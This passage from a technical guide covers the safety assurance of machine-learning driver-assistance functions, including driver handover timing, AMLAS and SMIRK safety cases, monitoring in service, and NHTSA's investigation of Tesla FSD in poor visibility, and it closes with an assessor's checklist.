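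The law rules out some limits on use. For example, EU law requires the distraction warning to work from 20 km/h, so a carmaker cannot restrict it to motorway speeds.

Reducing the function is often better than switching it off. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a car detects a stationary obstacle from 40 metres to 20. By Kaul and colleagues' formula, a car that slows from 50 to about 35 km/h can still stop in time without braking harder than before. Slowing down creates a new risk that a following driver runs into the car, so the tests need to include traffic behind it.

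Every limit also reduces availability, the share of driving time in which the function works. A driver who does not notice that the warning has switched itself off may still rely on it and be worse off than in a car with no such warning. Testers should drive across the boundary of the domain in both directions, check that the function stops and resumes in time, and ask the drivers afterwards whether they knew if it was on or off.

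### Handing over to the driver

According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the standard tacitly assumes that a car is safe once it has switched off a faulty function. This doesn't hold for a car that steers itself, which has to keep driving until somebody takes over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds after the request before the car begins to stop by itself, except after a severe failure. With illustrative values for the other two steps, the budget at 110 km/h is:

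| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor confirms the condition | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver takes over | 10 s | 306 m |
| The driver steadies the car and takes in the traffic | 5 s | 153 m |
| Total | 15.5 s | 474 m |

A handover therefore suits conditions that the car can detect well in advance, such as thickening fog. It cannot help with a pedestrian whom the network misses 40 metres ahead, because a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.9 seconds.

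Drivers also differ widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to do so without time pressure. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those occupied with another task were slower on average. People may react faster in an emergency, but a time budget based on the average driver would still be too short for the slowest. Drivers may also take the wheel before they understand the traffic, so a test should include a hazard shortly after the handover.

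Low sun can also defeat driver monitoring. When the sun is ahead, it may blind the forward camera, which triggers a handover to the driver. The same light may cast shadows on the driver's face that prevent the gaze network from detecting whether he is ready. A steering wheel sensor that detects his hands doesn't have this weakness, but it can't show where he is looking.

If the driver does not respond, the car has to slow down and stop, and a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard. The tests should therefore include drivers absorbed in a phone or asleep. If 60 representative drivers all take over within 10 seconds, the carmaker can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such drivers would take longer. Up to one handover in 20 could still end in an automatic stop.

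## Building the safety case and watching the system in service

A safety case connects the carmaker's test reports, clusters, risk estimates and change records in an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for such an argument but leaves the details to the supplier, so many projects follow a published method.

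### AMLAS, stage by stage

One such method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | Work | Example for the gaze network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network has to help meet | Report a downward gaze to the warning logic |
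| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness, and have experts or a simulation check them | No more than 10 misses in a row, at every head angle in the domain |
| 3. Data | Specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then produce three separate sets | Enough images for every five degrees of head angle |
| 4. Learning | Train on the development set and check the result on the internal test set | Compare several versions and keep one |
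| 5. Verification | Test on a third set that has not influenced the training in any way | New faces, tested by people who did not train the network |
| 6. Deployment | Build the network into the system, test the whole, and record the errors to expect | Test the warning in a car, including the timer |

Each of the six stages ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the network's safety case. Engineers usually draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to narrower claims and finally to evidence, with assumptions in separate boxes. The most important assumption in AMLAS is that the vehicle-level requirements are correct. If the carmaker's hazard analysis missed a hazard, the car can be dangerous even if all six stages succeed, so an assessor has to find where the carmaker justifies this assumption.

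*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. A gaze network could meet any accuracy requirement for its eight directions and still have no label for eyes looking at the middle, so the reviewers in stage 2 have to notice that this label is missing.

AMLAS covers only the network, applies mainly to networks trained once on labelled data, and ends with deployment. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers the whole vehicle, including its time in service. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it prescribes neither a design nor a numerical pass mark. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold in service. For a driver-assistance function such as the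 distraction warning, a supplier can use the standard's lists as a guide, but the standard was not written for such products.

### SMIRK: a complete public example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians. The team published SMIRK's program, its data and all 34 documents that AMLAS calls for. They believe this is the first complete and openly available safety case for such a component in a driver-assistance system.

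A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. The YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. If so, an input monitor checks whether the object resembles the training images, and the car brakes only if it does. The monitor is an autoencoder that reconstructs the image of the object and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The difference tends to be larger for unfamiliar objects.

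The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for no reason, which the driver cannot prevent. They therefore set a much stricter limit for false detections than for misses.

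All the images come from a driving simulator with eight human figures. The researchers ran each figure through 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Engineers who had not developed the network led the verification, with these results on 208,884 images:

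| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. They require that at least 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more. The system's 2.3% passes only because their results table gives the limit as 3%. The detector alone meets the requirement on sequences but not the one on false detections, so neither the full system nor the detector alone meets every requirement as written.

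Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, about nine for each false detection removed. All of these pedestrians were within 50 metres.

The rejections also fell mostly on one figure, the road worker. He is the only man in the verification set, and 2,546 of the 2,762 rejected images show a man. If a third of the close images show him, which is about 29,000, the system misses him in roughly 9% of them, above the limit of 7%. His work clothes may be the cause, since the monitor was trained on people in ordinary dress. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

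SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after a single wrong rejection, the car will not brake for that person at all. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid braking for a traffic cone, but it makes the share of missed images a poor measure of the risk to a road worker.

The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car braked at the first opportunity, but it still hit the pedestrian in two where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. It never braked for a shape in the 13 other scenarios, and the researchers report that all 38 also succeeded when repeated with slightly different values. But only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involve the road worker. Even if the 26 runs with shapes had been independent random trials, they would show only that the car brakes wrongly in fewer than 11% of such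 cases.

SMIRK runs only in simulation, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what someone has put there, so the system has never encountered a dog, a road sign or a plastic bag. Every simulated person has the same radar signature. The researchers have not systematically analysed how much of the safety argument would apply to a real car, but they expect the work on data and deployment to change most.

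The project's greatest strength is its openness. An outsider can find the mismatch in the limits and the trouble with the road worker from the published tables alone, which an assessor could not do with only a supplier's summary.

### Where cluster findings belong

Clustering SMIRK's missed pedestrians would probably have grouped many pictures of the road worker. In an AMLAS argument, that cluster would be evidence against the stage 5 claim that the network detects people whatever their appearance. Stage 3 would then need a new data requirement, such as a minimum number of people in work clothes, and stage 6 would need to list the problem as an expected error until someone fixes it.

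After a fix, the cluster supports a narrow positive claim, that the engineers found this condition and treated it. The evidence for the treatment is the later test on fresh images. For the gaze network, one branch of the argument could look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network meets the limit on consecutive misses when a shadow lies on the driver's face |
| Context | The definition of "shadow", with light angles and example images |
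| Evidence | 3,000 independent glances without a violation, and the comparison of the old and new network |
| Assumption | Rendered shadows affect the network as real ones do |
| Evidence for the assumption | A smaller test with photographs of real drivers |

Suppliers may also want to argue that the analysis found no new clusters, so no unsafe condition remains. This is weak evidence. The analysis reveals a condition only if the test images contain it, its failures form a cluster, and somebody describes the cluster correctly. For the second step, one can take the 85% coverage that VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN reached for infrequent scenarios. For the third, one can take the 51% of descriptions that were correct in the study by Johnson and colleagues. If there is an even chance that the test images contain the condition at all, the analysis finds it with a probability of

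0.5 × 0.85 × 0.51 ≈ 22%

Suppose the engineers thought beforehand that one more unsafe condition was as likely as not. When the analysis finds nothing, that probability falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.78) / (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

The inputs come from different experiments and the even chances are invented, but the result shows that finding nothing proves little when the search would probably have missed its target.

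Two independent searches say more. When several reviewers inspected SMIRK's requirements, Borg and colleagues used *capture-recapture*, a technique that ecologists use to count animals, to estimate the work that remained. Engineers can apply it to unsafe conditions. If one team finds n₁ conditions, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 12 unsafe conditions and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one remains to be found. The true number may well be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious conditions, and neither can find one that is missing from their shared test images.

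### Should the argument have a number?

Some engineers want to attach a degree of confidence to every claim and calculate the overall confidence in the case. People then have to state how sure they are, the weakest claim becomes visible, and a manager can see where another month of testing would help most. Claims about failure rates already have such numbers, because a test yields a confidence bound.

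Confidence in the separate arguments is hard to combine. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six AMLAS arguments. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be 74% confident in all six (0.95⁶). If the same flaw would undermine all six, the figure could be as high as 95%, and if the possible flaws never coincide, it is 70%. Nobody has measured how the doubts are related, so the assessor can't tell which figure applies.

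Many claims also have no measurable failure rate. No repeated experiment can show how often a list of hazards is complete, so "90% confident" is only an opinion about it. High scores for other claims can then hide missing evidence. In SMIRK's case, 99% confidence in the requirements argument would not have alerted anyone to the change from 1% to 3%.

Numbers are most useful where tests support them. For other claims, it is better to state the specific doubt, such as "we have not compared rendered and real shadows on dark skin", and what would settle it.

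### What to record in service

Cars on the road meet conditions that no test set contains, but they don't know when their network is wrong. The manufacturer has to choose events that often accompany a failure:

- A runtime monitor rejects images for longer than a second.
- The driver brakes or steers sharply although the function reported nothing.
- The driver overrides the function or switches it off.
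- Two sensors disagree, or a detected object appears or vanishes suddenly.
- The car crashes, or nearly does.

It should also record some moments chosen at random, because otherwise engineers never see failures that trigger none of these events and cannot tell how common a condition is. Each record should include the images from several seconds before the event, the speed, the lighting, the software version and the time of every alert.

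Much of this is not allowed for a driver monitor in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires distraction warning systems to keep only the data they need, withhold it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing. The makers of the gaze network would have to rely on complaints, workshop visits and test fleets whose drivers have agreed to be recorded.

Missing records weaken any conclusion from the field. If a fleet drives T hours without a recorded event, and the car records only a share r of all events, the 95% upper bound on their true rate is

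3 / (r × T)

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year covers 30 million hours a year. If the cars record every event, a year without one shows that the rate is below one per 10 million hours. If they record only a tenth of the events, the bound rises to one per million hours.

New failures can re-enter the analysis as follows:

1. People label the recorded images and keep those that meet the failure criterion.
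2. A program compares each failure with the existing clusters, using the same features and settings as before.
3. If it fits a cluster, the engineers count it under that condition and check whether the condition is more frequent than their risk estimate assumed.
4. If it fits none, it joins the noise images from earlier analyses.
5. Once a month, the engineers cluster this collection with a low MinPts, and inspect any new group.

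A single serious event, such as a collision with a pedestrian whom the network failed to detect, is reason enough for an investigation, even without a cluster of similar events.

### When an update reopens the analysis

Software updates can change a car overnight. How much of the safety case the engineers have to redo depends on what has changed:

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| The network has new weights | Tests under every condition, the comparison of old and new failures, clustering of the new ones, tests in the car |
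| A monitor has a new threshold | Its misses and false alarms under every condition, tests in the car |
| The camera, lens or windscreen is different | The checks on data, then everything that follows them |
| The warning has a new sound, colour or delay | Tests with drivers, and the calculation of the time they have |
| The function works in a new country, at higher speeds or at night | The hazard analysis, then all six AMLAS stages |
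| Drivers meet a condition more often than expected | The risk estimate, and possibly the countermeasure |

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how important such monitors are. FSD relies on cameras to steer, brake and accelerate under the driver's supervision. Its degradation detection system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

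The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024. The evaluation's final table lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the regulator opened a more thorough engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, which is often the last step before a recall. The analysis is to assess whether FSD can "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

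Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's findings, which describe a common pattern in the crashes it reviewed. The system did not recognise glare, fog or airborne dust that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are ordinary visibility conditions that an engineer could have listed in advance.

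Tesla says that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Drivers who do so can prevent many crashes, but the regulator's description of the nine crashes suggests that these drivers may not have known anything was wrong. Tesla has changed the detection system since the fatal crash, but according to Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

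The count of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform analysis of crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also cannot be converted into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in glare or fog. The crashes are evidence that the detection system fails under known conditions, but they do not show that FSD crashes more often than human drivers in those conditions.

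In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the regulator asks for much of what an assessor would want before a product goes on sale:

- how many images of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test sets contain, with ten random examples of each condition that triggers the detection system
- the numbers of correct and wrong detections, and the threshold
- the time from the first sight of an obstruction to its recognition, to the alert and to disengagement
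- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- any loss of correct detections after changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking

The regulator has also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and what tests it ran on how this affected drivers. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. In its documents up to July, the regulator refers to an "alleged defect" and gives no decision on a recall, so anyone citing the case in December 2026 should first check the regulator's file for Tesla's answer.

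### A checklist for the assessor

The assessor should choose the samples himself, including the unsafe condition whose file he examines from beginning to end.

| Ask for | Reject the answer if |
|---|---|
| The path from each hazard to a numerical limit on the network | The limit in the test report differs from the one in the requirement |
| Results for every condition and every group of people | The supplier has only averages |
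| Results for the network together with its monitors | The supplier tested the network alone |
| The origin of the verification images, and who has used them | They influenced training, or show people from the training set |
| All clusters, including unexplained ones and noise images | The supplier cannot say how small a group its method can still find |
| The evidence that a named condition causes failures | It consists only of similar-looking images |
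| The estimate of how often drivers meet the condition | It comes from the mix of images in the test set |
| A comparison of simulated and real images | The argument depends on simulation and there is no comparison |
| The shared weaknesses of redundant sensors | The supplier simply assumes independence |
| For each monitor, failures caught, correct images rejected and time left to the driver | Any of the three is missing, or the alert comes too late to act on |
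| A list of assumptions, with a person responsible for each | Nobody checks whether they still hold |
| The plan for service: events, share recorded, deadlines | It relies on crashes and complaints although the car could lawfully record more |
| The rule for updates | A higher average accuracy is enough for release |
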